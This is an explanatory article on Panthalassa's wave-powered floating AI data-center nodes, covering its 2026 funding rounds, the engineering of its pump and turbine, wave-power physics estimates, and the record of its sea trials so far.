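# Wave-powered AI data centers at sea and the $140 million investment in Panthalassa

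## The $140 million investment and what it pays for

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, builds floating steel machines that generate electricity from ocean waves and use it on board to run artificial intelligence (AI) chips. On 4 May 2026 it announced that it had raised $140 million in a Series B, which usually means a young company's second large sale of shares. Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, led the financing. The announcement gave no valuation. *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on one person familiar with the terms, that the deal valued the company at close to $1 billion. The Information, a technology news outlet, later reported roughly the same figure and said it included the new money. At that valuation, the May investors bought about 14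 percent of Panthalassa.

Most of them were new to the company. They included John Doerr, whom Energy Digital's *Panthalassa* describes as an early backer of Google and Amazon, and the investment funds of Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, and Max Levchin, another PayPal co-founder. Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI chips, also invested, as did Fortescue Ventures and a venture fund of Hanwha Asset Management. Five earlier backers returned: Founders Fund, Gigascale Capital, Lowercarbon Capital, Unless and WovenEarth. Founders Fund is Thiel's venture firm, and according to Rogelberg it first backed Panthalassa in 2018, while Thiel's 2026 money comes from his personal fund. Because Thiel, the lead investor, already had a connection to the company, the valuation is somewhat weaker evidence of its worth than a price negotiated by an outsider would be.

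Panthalassa said it would use the money to finish a pilot factory near Portland and speed up the deployment of Ocean-3, a pilot series of machines due to go into the northern Pacific in 2026. It planned to start commercial service in 2027.

Panthalassa calls each machine a node. In an interview with Latitude Media (2026), chief executive Garth Sheldon-Coulson compared its shape to an upright lollipop, with a wide hollow head floating at the surface and a long tube hanging beneath it. As the node rises and falls with the waves, seawater moves up the tube into a pressurized reservoir and runs out through a turbine, which drives a generator. The electricity powers AI chips in a sealed compartment, the sea cools them, and a satellite link sends the results to land. The node has no anchor and no cable to shore. According to Latitude Media, the tube is 50 to 80 meters long, the head is 15 to 30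 meters wide, and the node generates up to one megawatt. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 3 December 2026, describes Ocean-3 as much smaller, at 170 feet long and 25 feet wide (about 52 by 8 meters), with about 30 kilowatts of power. Ocean-4, the first commercial model, should generate about 200 kilowatts, a fifth of the megawatt in the company's general description.

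### What a data center needs, and why land is short of it

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run calculations for people elsewhere. It needs cooling as well as power, because nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips turns into heat. AI uses these computers for two different jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model and usually requires a great many chips that exchange data constantly. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A language model reads requests and writes answers as tokens, which are fragments of text, often a few letters long. Panthalassa proposes to do inference, which suits a scattered fleet better than training does because different machines can answer different requests without much contact among them.

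Engineers measure the size of a data center by its electrical power. A kilowatt is a rate, like speed, and a megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts. A kilowatt-hour is an amount, the energy that one kilowatt delivers in an hour. An Ocean-3 node that produced 30 kilowatts day and night would generate 720 kilowatt-hours a day, and an Ocean-4 node at 200 kilowatts would generate 4,800. The Jerusalem Post compares the Ocean-4 figure to the demand of a small neighborhood. AI companies on land now plan in gigawatts, each equal to 1,000 megawatts. To match one gigawatt, Panthalassa would need 5,000 Ocean-4 nodes, or 1,000 nodes of one megawatt each, assuming every node delivered its full figure around the clock. Waves vary, so a node's average output over a year will be lower than its maximum, and the published figures of 30 and 200 kilowatts are not labeled as either.

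These quantities are small compared with a gigawatt campus, and the case for going to sea rests on how hard it has become to get large ones on land. The main obstacle is connecting to the grid. A developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines, substations and power plants can carry the extra load. If they can't, someone has to build what is missing while other applicants wait in the same line. Mike Schroepfer, a former chief technology officer of Meta who founded Gigascale Capital, told Latitude Media that a grid hookup takes five to seven years. Schroepfer has money in Panthalassa, so he has an interest in giving a high number. But energy analysts at Wood Mackenzie, whose report Rogelberg cites, found in 2026 that slow growth in electricity capacity was holding back data center construction.

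Water is a second constraint. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating fresh water, so in dry places they compete with farms and households for it. Residents have also begun to organize. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that battles over land-based sites are intensifying, and that opponents often cite the sites' power and water use. By December, the Jerusalem Post was describing a national political backlash in the United States. Futurism's *Surf N' Turf* classes more than half of the data centers due to open in 2026 as severely delayed or cancelled, though this figure combines the two.

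A node at sea avoids the wait for a utility connection, the need for fresh water and conflicts with neighbors. Panthalassa's announcement also lists supply chain bottlenecks among the problems of data centers on land, but its nodes need the same AI chips, and the company must compete with other buyers for them. Latitude Media notes that countries with plenty of open land, such as the United States and Australia, can instead build commercially proven solar and wind power, increasingly with storage, so computing at sea may not be worth the trouble for them in the short term.

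### The company since 2016

Sheldon-Coulson and Brian Moffat founded Panthalassa a decade before AI's demand for power became a political issue. Sheldon-Coulson had been a senior investment associate at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Moffat, now chief innovation officer, had developed a wave energy system for Spindrift Energy, according to GeekWire. Sheldon-Coulson says they incorporated in 2016, the same week that the AI program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. He told Latitude Media that they had concluded the grid would probably fall short by around 2030 if demand for computing kept growing exponentially.

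Sheldon-Coulson says Panthalassa filed patents in 2017 on clusters of wave-powered computers at sea and on computing grids of self-propelled wave machines that organize themselves. If so, the filings came five years before ChatGPT, which would weaken any suspicion that a struggling wave energy firm added AI to its pitch once investors wanted it.

The idea also addresses the old problem of how to sell wave power. The strongest waves are far from shore, and Bryson Robertson, who directs the Institute for Integrated Energy Systems at the University of Victoria, estimates that an undersea cable costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a handful of miles. A machine that uses its electricity on the spot doesn't need a cable. Besides running AI, the company is looking into using the power to make synthetic fuel on board, which ships would collect.

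Panthalassa is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Its stated purpose is a sustainable future for the Earth through the energy of the oceans. This legal form does not require the company to achieve any particular environmental result.

Panthalassa tested prototypes at sea in 2021 and 2024, and in 2022 it began building them in Vancouver, Washington, across the Columbia River from Portland. In May 2026, when the company had 120 employees, a spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that it had raised $210 million in total. That leaves about $70 million for the ten years before the Series B, half the size of the new round. Silicon Florist, a local startup news site, titled its 2026 article *Quietly raising one of the largest rounds in Portland startup history*.

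### The factory and the next $250 million

Within three months of the announcement, The Information reported that Panthalassa was raising another $225 million at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, again including the new money. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Silicon Florist's *Panthalassa rides the AI wave to a purported $2B valuation* (2026) covered the report on 6 August. The pilot machine, Ocean-3, had not yet gone to sea, so its results could not have caused the valuation to double over the summer.

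On 6 November Panthalassa opened the Vancouver factory that the May investment was meant to complete. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) describes the plant as the company's first attempt to move from building nodes one at a time to an assembly line. The plant will test the manufacturing method as much as the product, because the company hopes to copy the plant at other sites around the world.

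Sheldon-Coulson announced a further $250 million on 3 December. Turoczy (2026), in *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the money came at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, and treats it as the result of the search for funding that began in the summer. This is the most likely reading, because the valuation is the same and the sum is close to the $225 million sought then. OPB had also reported in November that the company had raised more than $300 million during the year, which makes sense only if OPB was already counting much of the later money. On this reading, Panthalassa has raised about $460 million since 2016, about $390 million of it in 2026. Adding the summer's $225 million separately would probably count the same money twice.

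Public accounts do not settle whether the $250 million is a new round or an extension of the Series B. The web address of the Portland Business Journal article that Turoczy links to contains the words "series b", which suggests an extension. The price suggests a new round, because a company extending a round typically sells more shares on or near the original terms. If the $2 billion valuation includes the new money, investors valued Panthalassa at about $1.75 billion before investing, some 75 percent more than just after the May deal. Panthalassa may have kept the Series B name but charged a new price. Either way, the May investors' shares had gained about 75 percent on paper in seven months.

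In May, Panthalassa planned to deploy the Ocean-3 series during 2026. By early December, the first vessel had reached its last stop before the open sea, with about four weeks left before the end of the year.

### Why the investors say they paid

Thiel and Doerr have both described how desirable Panthalassa's technology would be if it worked. Thiel explained his reasoning briefly in the May announcement, saying that the future "demands more compute than we can imagine" and that Panthalassa "has opened the ocean frontier". The second phrase fits his long-standing interest in the ocean. In 2008 he gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which promotes permanent, self-governing settlements in waters outside any country's jurisdiction. Rogelberg judges that Thiel has less faith in such settlements as a near-term prospect but is still interested in ocean ventures. Doerr spoke of a "triple win"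 in which workers benefit, communities benefit and the United States gains a strategic asset.

Schroepfer, who expanded Meta's data centers by gigawatts and ran into the physical limits on building them, argues that this is a good time for a new energy source that comes with cold seawater and needs no grid connection. Wave power would ease the shortage of electricity for AI, and AI would be the rich customer that wave power has never had, one whose demand for computing could pay for the technology's development. Space Capital, an investor, makes a similar argument in its summary, *Panthalassa*, citing limits on land, permits, cooling and energy. It expects demand for AI computing to approach a terawatt, or a million megawatts.

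Clay Dumas, another investor, made the strongest claim. He told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks relayed by the Jerusalem Post, that land, permits and the grid queue would no longer set the pace of growth, and that the only question would be "Can we build a bigger factory?" His reasoning has some merit. Each power plant or data center on land is a construction project that differs by site and needs its own permits and grid connection. Identical nodes built on an assembly line could get cheaper with practice, as factory goods often do, and a second factory would double the output.

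But the factory would have to be very large. To add one gigawatt of Ocean-4 nodes a year, Panthalassa would need to finish about 14 steel vessels every day and get each one to a distant part of the ocean. Even if each node produced a full megawatt, the company would need to finish nearly three a day. The claim also assumes that the nodes survive at sea, that someone can repair them at tolerable cost, that the satellite link has room for their traffic, and that customers want the kind of computing they provide. The consultant Michael Barnard, a frequent critic of energy startups, describes the nodes as "a stack of hard technologies and harder operations". If Barnard is right, building a bigger factory too early would only produce more nodes that do not yet work well enough.

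Robertson's case for the investment is more modest and perhaps the most persuasive. Wave energy companies have rarely had the money for more than one or two prototypes, so a single failure could finish them. In 2025 alone, AW-Energy of Finland filed for bankruptcy and the American firm AquaHarmonics ceased operations. With the money raised in May, Panthalassa can afford to build a node, watch it fail, and build a better one several times over, starting with Ocean-3. That takes years, and Robertson warns against expecting it to move as fast as software.

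## How a node turns waves into electricity

Ocean waves carry a lot of energy, but they deliver it slowly. A swell lifts and drops a floating object about once every 8 to 20 seconds, whereas a generator works best when it turns fast, steadily and in one direction. Converting the slow rise and fall into fast rotation is most of the difficulty in designing a wave energy converter, a machine that turns the motion of waves into electricity. Panthalassa uses pumped seawater to make this conversion.

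The fullest public description of the pump is *Inertial Hydrodynamic Pump and Wave Engine* (2023), a patent application filed in February 2021. A related patent of the same title lists Lone Gull Holdings of Portland as the applicant and Sheldon-Coulson, Moffat and Dan Place, the company's first hire, as the inventors. Patent applicants try to cover as many variants as they can, so the machine in the water may not match any of the drawings in detail. But the principle is the same throughout, and it matches Sheldon-Coulson's explanation of the node in interviews.

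### The pump

Below the float hangs a long steel tube, open at the bottom and narrower near the top. In one version the upper opening has about an eighth of the area of the lower one. The tube is full of seawater that can slide up and down inside it, and the pump works because this column is heavy and slow to change direction. A tube 4 meters across and 60 meters long, to take round numbers, would hold more than 750 tonnes of water. The cycle runs as follows:

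1. The node drops from a crest toward a trough. The narrowing part of the tube comes down on the water inside and pushes it downward.
2. The next wave lifts the node. The water in the tube is still moving down and keeps going for a moment, so hull and water part company. The level in the tube falls, and air fills the gap at the top.
3. With less water in the tube, the pressure at its open bottom is now higher outside than inside. Seawater pushes in from below, and the column stops, reverses and gathers speed upward.
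4. The node drops again and meets the rising column. The narrowing forces the water through a smaller opening, which speeds it up, and some of it shoots out of the top into a closed chamber inside the float.
5. The water collects at the bottom of the chamber, the reservoir, and drains through a separate pipe past a turbine, which turns the generator.

The tube is long so that its mouth reaches nearly still water. A wave's motion weakens with depth, and half a wavelength down it is about 4 percent of its strength at the surface. A 10-second wave in deep water is 156 meters long, so the water is nearly still at 78 meters. In Latitude Media's podcast interview *Building inference data centers on the high seas*, Sheldon-Coulson said that a node reaches 70 to 100 meters down, which puts the mouth of the tube at about the right depth. If the tube were short, the water at its mouth would rise and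 fall with the hull, leaving less relative motion between them to generate electricity. Sheldon-Coulson called the column of water in the tube a sort of "liquid piston".

In the patent filings, the water usually flows from the turbine back to the sea. Sheldon-Coulson instead described a nearly closed loop, in which the water returns to the main tube and circulates again, mixing with fresh seawater only at the open bottom.

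The American patent *Inertial hydrodynamic pump and wave engine*, granted in June 2023, covers the idea very broadly, as a buoy with a hanging tube, wider at the bottom than at the top, that throws water upward as it bobs. The patent protects the invention from copying but doesn't show how much power it produces, because patent examiners look at novelty and don't measure output.

### The reservoir and the comparison with a dam

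"On the inside, it works just like a hydroelectric dam," Sheldon-Coulson told the Wall Street Journal, as The Jerusalem Post reported. Place coined the company's term, "ocean hydro". The comparison fits the second half of the cycle well. Behind a dam, water stands higher than the river below, and its weight drives it through a turbine at a pressure that barely changes from minute to minute. A node also holds water under pressure and releases it through a turbine in one direction. Some versions raise the reservoir above sea level, as a dam does. Others seal the reservoir and use a pocket of compressed air to push the water out.

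*Pressure-Regulating Hydrodynamic Pump and Wave Engine* (2024), a later application, gives figures for the sealed version. The air pocket is kept at 120 to 200 kilopascals, compared with about 100 for the atmosphere. At 150 kilopascals, the air pushes as hard as an extra 5 meters of water would. Like a very low dam, the node therefore needs a lot of water to generate much power. If the turbine and generator convert 80 percent of the energy, a node running on the equivalent of a 5-meter drop needs about 5 cubic meters of water a second for 200 kilowatts and 25 for a megawatt. To produce a megawatt in 10-second waves, it would have to push about 250 tonnes of water into its reservoir with every wave. At the top of the pressure range, it would need half as much.

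The air pressure also varies. As the column surges up and down, it compresses and expands the air above it, so a nominal pressure of 150 kilopascals can swing between 120 and 180 within a single wave. Uncorrected, those swings would reach the turbine and wear out its blades and bearings. The design in the 2024 application adds a second chamber on the outlet side of the turbine, with its air space connected to the one above the reservoir. Pressure then changes equally on both sides, so the pressure difference that drives the turbine hardly changes. The chamber drains to the sea through a small hole, so when the node bobs deeper and the outside pressure rises, the water level in the chamber takes many seconds to respond. By then the node is usually on its way up again.

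A second device sets the average pressure in the air pocket. If the pressure is too low for the waves, more water arrives than the turbine can use, and the surplus runs back down the tube, where its energy is lost. If the pressure is too high, it holds the water column down and little water gets in. Any fixed pressure therefore suits only one wave strength. To adjust it, the application adds a trompe, an old device that compresses air with falling water. When the reservoir is too full, the excess water pours down a pipe with a narrow throat, draws in outside air and carries the bubbles into the air pocket, raising the pressure. When the water level drops too far, air escapes by the same route. This lets the node adapt to rougher or calmer weather without a mechanical compressor, which would be hard to repair in mid-ocean.

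A node can't store energy for nearly as long as a large dam, which can hold back months of river flow. If the reservoir of a node 20 meters across fell by 1 meter, it would release 314 cubic meters of water. At the pressure given above, that would yield 200 kilowatts for about a minute, or a megawatt for 13 seconds. This is enough to cover the gap between waves, and even a short run of small ones, but the node needs a battery to supply power through a calm afternoon.

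### How much power the waves carry

Engineers describe the strength of a sea by its wave energy flux, the power that passes across each meter of wave crest. In deep water it is

flux (kilowatts per meter) ≈ 0.49 × H² × T

where H is the significant wave height in meters and T is the energy period in seconds. The significant wave height is the average height, from trough to crest, of the highest third of the waves, which is close to what an experienced sailor would estimate by eye. The energy period is needed because a real sea mixes waves of many lengths. It is the one period at which a train of identical waves, holding the same energy, would carry the same power.

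The formula multiplies an amount of energy by a speed. In a sea with 3-meter waves, each square meter of surface holds about 5.7 kilojoules. If the waves have a period of 10 seconds, that energy travels at 7.8 meters a second. The product is 44 kilowatts per meter of crest, which matches 0.49 × 3² × 10. Power rises with the square of the height, so waves twice as high carry four times the power.

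Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that waves in the best regions average 4 to 4.5 meters over the year, and that an average of 2.5 megawatts of wave power flows through an object 15 meters across. That would require 167 kilowatts per meter of width. With a 12-second period, a fair figure for long ocean swell, waves of that height carry 94 to 119 kilowatts per meter. The true average is somewhat higher because rough days raise it more than calm days lower it, but even with a generous allowance for this, the 15 meters receive 1.6 to 2 megawatts. For 4.5-meter waves to supply 2.5 megawatts, their energy period would have to average about 15 seconds, the top of the range the company gives for typical ocean waves in its 2024 application. The claim is therefore probably too high by a quarter or more, though this hardly matters to the project because the supply of wave power isn't what limits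 a node.

### How much of it a float can catch

A float of a given size can absorb only a limited amount of power. Its capture width is the length of wave crest that carries as much power as the float absorbs. For example, a float that absorbs 88 kilowatts from waves carrying 44 kilowatts per meter of crest has a capture width of 2 meters.

The engineering magazine Machine Design notes that the capture width of a point absorber, a float much smaller than a wavelength, can be larger than the float itself. The float absorbs a wave by making another wave that cancels part of it. As it moves up and down, it sends out rings in all directions, and behind the float the rings overlap with the passing wave and flatten it. But the rings also spread forward and sideways, where they mostly carry energy away. Theorists showed in the 1970s that the capture width of any round device that absorbs energy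 through vertical motion cannot exceed the wavelength divided by 2π. A regular 10-second wave is 156 meters long, so the limit is about 25 meters, however small the float. In the 3-meter sea, that amounts to 1.1 megawatts.

No small float comes close to this limit, because it would have to make a very large ring of waves. Consider identical waves 2.1 meters high, which carry the same power as the mixed 3-meter sea. A float 10 meters across would have to move about 16 meters from the top of each stroke to the bottom to capture all the power in a 25-meter width of these waves. It would rise out of the water and sink below the surface well before its stroke got that long.

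The same obstacle can be expressed as a limit that a float's volume sets on its power. Power is force times speed. The force of the waves on a float depends on its area at the waterline, and its speed depends on how far it can travel before it is completely out of the water or completely under it. Together, these limit the power a simple float can absorb, in kilowatts, to about 7.9 × V × h ÷ T, where V is its volume in cubic meters, h is the height of the regular wave and T is the wave's period. For a sphere 8 meters across, roughly the width of Ocean-3, the limit is 450 kilowatts in the same sea, less than half the theoretical 1.1 megawatts. Reaching it would take a full stroke in perfect time with every wave, which no machine manages in a sea where each wave differs from the last. Heaving buoys generally absorb well under a third of the power that crosses their own width.

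A wider float can move much less, since the push grows with the square of its width. At 30 meters across, a meter or two either way is enough. Sheldon-Coulson said that returns diminish beyond 25 or 30 meters, which fits this theory, because at that size the hull is already about as wide as the most crest it could capture.

The table applies this to four sea conditions. The first is a rough figure for midsummer off Oregon, and the third uses Sheldon-Coulson's wave heights with a 12-second period. The last two columns show the length of wave crest that would yield 200 kilowatts or 1 megawatt if a node converted all of its power into electricity.

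| Sea | Height and period | Flux (kW per meter) | Limit on capture width | Crest for 200 kW | Crest for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon summer | 1.5 m, 8 s | 9 | 16 m | 23 m | 113 m |
| Worked example | 3 m, 10 s | 44 | 25 m | 4.5 m | 23 m |
| Southern Ocean average | 4.25 m, 12 s | 106 | 36 m | 1.9 m | 9.4 m |
| Severe storm | 10 m, 14 s | 686 | 49 m | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |

In the 3-meter sea, generating a megawatt would require a capture width of 23 meters even with no losses. The theoretical maximum is 25 meters, so a megawatt is not achievable there in practice. In the average southern sea, the required capture width is 9.4 meters without losses, or about 14 meters if splashing, friction, the turbine and the generator waste a third of the energy the hull absorbs. A hull 15 meters across would then have to absorb almost all the wave energy that crossed it, and one 30 meters across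 nearly half.

Panthalassa claims that a full-scale node generates up to a megawatt. That is believable as the peak output of the largest hull in a strong sea, but averaging a megawatt over the year would require a float about as good as any yet built, or better. TBPN Digest's *Panthalassa is building ocean-based energy platforms to power distributed AI compute* (2025), a summary of an interview with Sheldon-Coulson, puts the range at 200 kilowatts to 1 megawatt, with a more useful nominal figure of around 400 kilowatts. After losses, generating 400 kilowatts in the average southern sea requires a capture width of 5 to 6 meters, which is less than a fifth of a 30-meter hull and well within what heaving buoys achieve. The 200 kilowatts announced for Ocean-4 would require about half that width.

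### Calm spells, storms and seasons

In its May announcement, Panthalassa said its nodes generate electricity "around the clock". Waves are better suited to this than sunlight or wind because they build up over hundreds of miles of water and then travel for days with little loss of energy, so they keep coming after the wind has dropped. Surf in Hawaii may come from a storm off Alaska. Sheldon-Coulson calls the ocean a solar battery because waves store energy from sunlight, which drives the winds that raise them.

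But the steadiness depends heavily on the node's location. Off Oregon, winter waves of about 3.5 meters and 11 seconds carry 66 kilowatts per meter of crest, while the summer sea in the table carries 9. A node that could run all its chips in July would waste most of the power available in January. In the summer sea, no heaving node of any size could generate 200 kilowatts, because it would have to absorb the energy from a wider stretch of crest than the theoretical limit allows.

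The Ocean-3 pilots will operate in these northern seas, but Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that later fleets will operate mainly in the Southern Hemisphere. There, westerly winds blow around Antarctica year-round with almost no land in the way. He said the waves drop only to 3 or 3.5 meters in the southern summer and never really go below 3.

This is plausible for monthly averages but not for every hour. Wave heights roughly fit a lognormal distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. If they average 4.25 meters with a standard deviation of a third of that, which would be steady by ocean standards, they fall below 3 meters about 18 percent of the time and below 2 meters a little over 1 percent of the time, or about five days a year. Waves 2 meters high with a 10-second period carry 20 kilowatts per meter, less than a fifth of the average. Calms also tend to come in spells as quiet weather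 systems pass over, so these hours would mostly be clustered rather than scattered through the year.

Sheldon-Coulson allows for this. The company runs simulated nodes through 11 years of historical weather and finds that the best designs can supply their chips between 99 and 99.8 percent of the time. The remaining 18 to 88 hours a year are mostly summer spells of about half a day, when the node drops to around half power but keeps running. These results depend on how well the company has modeled its own hull, and only a long deployment in southern waters can check them.

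Still, such figures are possible if the chips need little power for the size of the hull. A node can hold its output constant in weak seas only by wasting power in strong ones. A node whose chips need only what it can produce in the 3-meter sea would leave more than half of the available power unused in the average southern sea, assuming its capture width stays the same. A big hull could power 200 kilowatts of chips this way, though it would have to convert the power in 4.5 meters of wave crest into electricity when the waves are 3 meters high. It could not do the same for a megawatt, so the megawatt and 99 percent claims, though each defensible, can't both be true of the same node.

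A battery powers the chips through short gaps in wave power. Sheldon-Coulson says most nodes will carry enough storage to run the chips for two to four hours, which takes 400 to 800 kilowatt-hours at 200 kilowatts. If the waves still supply half the power, the battery lasts four to eight hours, which is still too short for a half-day lull. In their application, the inventors mention storage for a whole day without waves, which would take 4,800 kilowatt-hours, six times the capacity of the larger battery.

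The alternative is to use less power. The inventors describe switching off some of the computers as the waves weaken, running the rest at a lower clock speed, or pausing programs and restarting them later. They also propose using wave forecasts to choose tasks that fit the expected power. Some of these adjustments could happen from second to second, an idea that first made sense for cryptocurrency chips, which lose little when they stop and start. AI chips are expensive, so their owner wants them running all the time, which justifies a battery, according to Latitude Media's podcast. A language model slowed to half speed still answers requests, but it is unclear whether customers will accept the delay.

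Throttling the chips also changes how fast water flows from the reservoir. The more current the chips draw, the more the generator resists the turbine, which slows the flow. *Reservoir-Regulating Digital Load Control* (2022) describes a controller that uses this link. By matching the rate of computing to the available energy, it also controls how fast the node uses its stored water. The chips help keep the machine in balance, because the turbine would spin too fast and might be damaged if their load suddenly vanished.

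Storms bring too much power. A 10-meter sea carries nearly 16 times the power of the 3-meter one, and a generator that could use it all would not be worth the money. NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, compares this to wind turbines, which turn their blades to shed power in high winds because those winds are too rare to justify a giant generator. In a node, surplus water runs back down the tube, and the pressure regulator makes it harder for more to come in. The inventors also suggest taking on water so that the hull floats deeper and responds less to the waves. Shedding power in this way does not reduce the force of the waves hitting the steel.

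### What one turbine gains and gives up

Unlike wind power, which long ago settled on a tower with three blades, wave power has never had a standard design. In an overview of the PacWave test site off Oregon that covers American projects in particular, Hellin (2025) lists this lack of convergence among the industry's main challenges, along with the low price of rival renewables.

The main types of wave energy converter differ in which part the waves move. In a hinged converter such as the Pelamis, a chain of long floating segments bends at the joints as waves run along it, and hydraulic rams in the joints pump oil through a motor. A flap converter, such as the one designed by the bankrupt company AW-Energy, stands on the seabed near the shore and swings back and forth like a door. Both types take power directly from the moving parts. They can be efficient, but every wave moves the hinges,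 seals and rams, and a machine in 10-second waves completes more than 3 million cycles a year.

The node most closely resembles an oscillating water column, a chamber with its bottom open to the sea. Water rises and falls inside the chamber, pushing air out through a turbine and sucking it back in. Because the air reverses direction with every wave, the column needs a special turbine that spins the same way in either flow, which usually makes it less efficient. The idea of pumping water with such a column is older than Panthalassa's patents. In Machine Design's *Wave-driven water pump has no moving parts* (2011), the inventor Gangolf Jobb describes modifying one to lift water directly, for draining low-lying land, and reports a successful test of a small prototype in the North Sea.

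The node has very few moving parts compared with all of these. Its turbine and generator, joined on one shaft, can be the only ones in the power system, and its pump needs no valves. Water flows through the turbine fairly steadily in one direction, and more than a century of hydroelectric engineering offers proven designs for such a flow. The node pushes against the heavy column of water inside it, so it doesn't need to push against the seabed.

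A converter with rams or an electric drive can change its resistance from moment to moment, which keeps it in step with the waves and can raise its capture width considerably. A node cannot do this because its reservoir sits between the turbine and the waves. The reservoir shields the turbine from each surge, but it also prevents the generator from adjusting the hull's response to the next wave. The shape of the steel largely determines that response, and the pressure regulator can correct it only slowly. The inventors suggest fitting several tubes of different lengths, each suited to different waves, but that means more steel.

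A node also loses energy as water passes through the narrowing, splashes into the chamber and falls to the surface of the reservoir. So it probably needs a larger hull than a well-controlled converter would for the same power. That may be a good trade hundreds of miles from a repair yard, where a simple machine that keeps running can produce more energy than an efficient one that breaks down. But all of the node's output depends on one turbine, and if that fails, the chips have only the battery.

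## What the prototypes have shown at sea

Panthalassa put three prototypes in the water between 2021 and 2024 but has not published the output of any of them. In its May 2026 announcement, the company said that Ocean-1, Wavehopper and Ocean-2 had "proved" power generation, propulsion, autonomy and computing at sea, but gave no measurements. Public information about the tests comes mostly from local newspapers, a government database and Sheldon-Coulson's interviews.

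### Ocean-1 and Wavehopper

Panthalassa launched Ocean-1 from Port Angeles, Washington, in 2021 and tested it in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, according to The Daily Herald's *That mysterious floating object near Everett?* (2024). Port Angeles is about 60 miles in from the open Pacific. tech360.tv's *Ocean 2 Wave Energy System Demonstrates Power Generation* (2025) reports that a team of 13 built the prototype with fairly simple systems, and that it showed the hull's shape could pump water and generate power. The article is an AI-assisted summary that seems to follow a film by the company, so this is probably Panthalassa's own account, reported secondhand.

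PRIMRE's *Ocean-2*, an entry in the US Department of Energy's marine energy database, describes Ocean-1 as built and tested to produce hydrogen on board, which a node can do by using its electricity to split water. Panthalassa may have filed patents on computing at sea in 2017, but it built hardware for hydrogen first. The company has not published Ocean-1's dimensions, how long it ran or how much hydrogen it made.

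In January 2022 Panthalassa raised $50 million, according to My Everett News (2024), and it hired about 50 more people to build a larger machine.

Wavehopper's size, test site, running time and output are not public. Sheldon-Coulson dates it to 2024, the same year as Ocean-2.

### Three weeks with Ocean-2

Ocean-2 was about 200 feet long, with a top about 30 feet across, the Herald reported. Tech360.tv gives a more exact length of 65.5 meters, or 215 feet. A tug towed the machine lying flat, and the crew then took about 31 minutes to turn it upright. The three main goals were to avoid injuries, keep the machine from sinking and collect data.

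On 13 February 2024, Sheldon-Coulson told The Daily Herald that Ocean-2 was just coming back from a three-week sea trial. So the trial must have begun in late January, around the time of a one-day test in Everett that My Everett News reported. That test may have been a rehearsal or the first day of the trial.

Sources disagree about where Ocean-2 was tested. The Herald reported that the trial took place in the Strait of Juan de Fuca. PRIMRE's *Ocean-2 Puget Sound Trial* places it in Puget Sound, the inlet where Everett lies, and classes the site as a constricted channel. Panthalassa's home page calls the test "Our Pacific Ocean pilot deployment". The Herald's account is the most likely to be right, because its reporter spoke to Sheldon-Coulson as the machine returned, and the database entry may reflect only the port it left from. Ocean swell does enter the strait from the west, so the company's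 phrase has some basis, but it suggests a more exposed test than the Herald described.

According to PRIMRE, the trial tested power generation, satellite communication and other systems that a working node would need. The team recorded the power in kilowatts, and tech360.tv reports that the machine was still generating after the crew went to sleep. Neither account gives the power output or how many hours of the three weeks Ocean-2 spent generating.

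Ocean-2's output can be roughly estimated from the waves of 1.83 meters (6 feet) that the crew expected around midday. If those waves had a period of 8 seconds, they carried about 13 kilowatts per meter of crest, or 120 kilowatts across the float. If Ocean-2 captured 10 to 30 percent of that, it would have produced 12 to 36 kilowatts. The 50-kilowatt figure that circulates online is unreliable because it comes from a TechEBlog article that names the wrong chief executive and describes a bending, modular machine unlike anything Panthalassa has built.

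PRIMRE estimates Ocean-2's technology readiness at level 7 out of 9, which usually means that a prototype close to full size has worked in the conditions it was designed for. That rating seems generous, since Panthalassa tested the node for three weeks in a strait but designed it to work far from shore. Sheldon-Coulson considers the prototypes built so far to be full-scale for the northern Pacific and says the nodes for the Southern Hemisphere will be "quite a bit bigger".

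### Computing on the earlier prototypes

Panthalassa's claim to have proved computing at sea appears to conflict with a Latitude Media article from the same month, which described Ocean-1 and Ocean-2 as tests of energy production without data center components. Sheldon-Coulson largely resolved the conflict in a later interview on Latitude Media's podcast. He said the company had "done compute in the past" but that the Ocean-3 series would be the first to run inference at sea.

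So some kind of computing did take place on at least one prototype. It may have been on Wavehopper, which the May article did not discuss, or on an ordinary computer rather than data center hardware. Panthalassa has not said which chips it used, how much power they drew or what work they did. Almost any modern vessel that steers itself has a computer on board, so the claim, even if true, is little evidence of whether a rack of AI chips will run for months inside a node.

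There is somewhat more to go on for propulsion. Sheldon-Coulson says he has videos of the prototypes steering figure eights at sea.

### Ocean-3, still waiting to sail

Ocean-3 is the first node to carry graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. In the podcast, Sheldon-Coulson said the first unit would start entering the water in October 2026, followed by two more by spring or summer 2027. Ocean-3 missed the October date, and the Jerusalem Post reported on 4 December that it had reached its final stop before heading out. Haberler's *Panthalassa'nın dalga enerjili yüzen veri merkezi Ocean 3 Pasifik'e açılacak* (2026), an Anadolu Agency story from the same day, reported that the vessel was preparing to enter the Pacific after final checks and would go into service in 2027. The two-month delay is small for a new kind of vessel, but it means Ocean-3 has produced no results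 at sea.

Ocean-3, the vessel now waiting to sail, is 52 meters long, according to the Jerusalem Post and Haberler. In November, TechSpot gave the node's length as 278 feet, or about 85 meters, and the podcast's host used the same figure for nodes in general. The larger figure probably refers to the later nodes for southern waters, because it falls within the 70 to 100 meters of depth that Sheldon-Coulson gives for the design as a whole.

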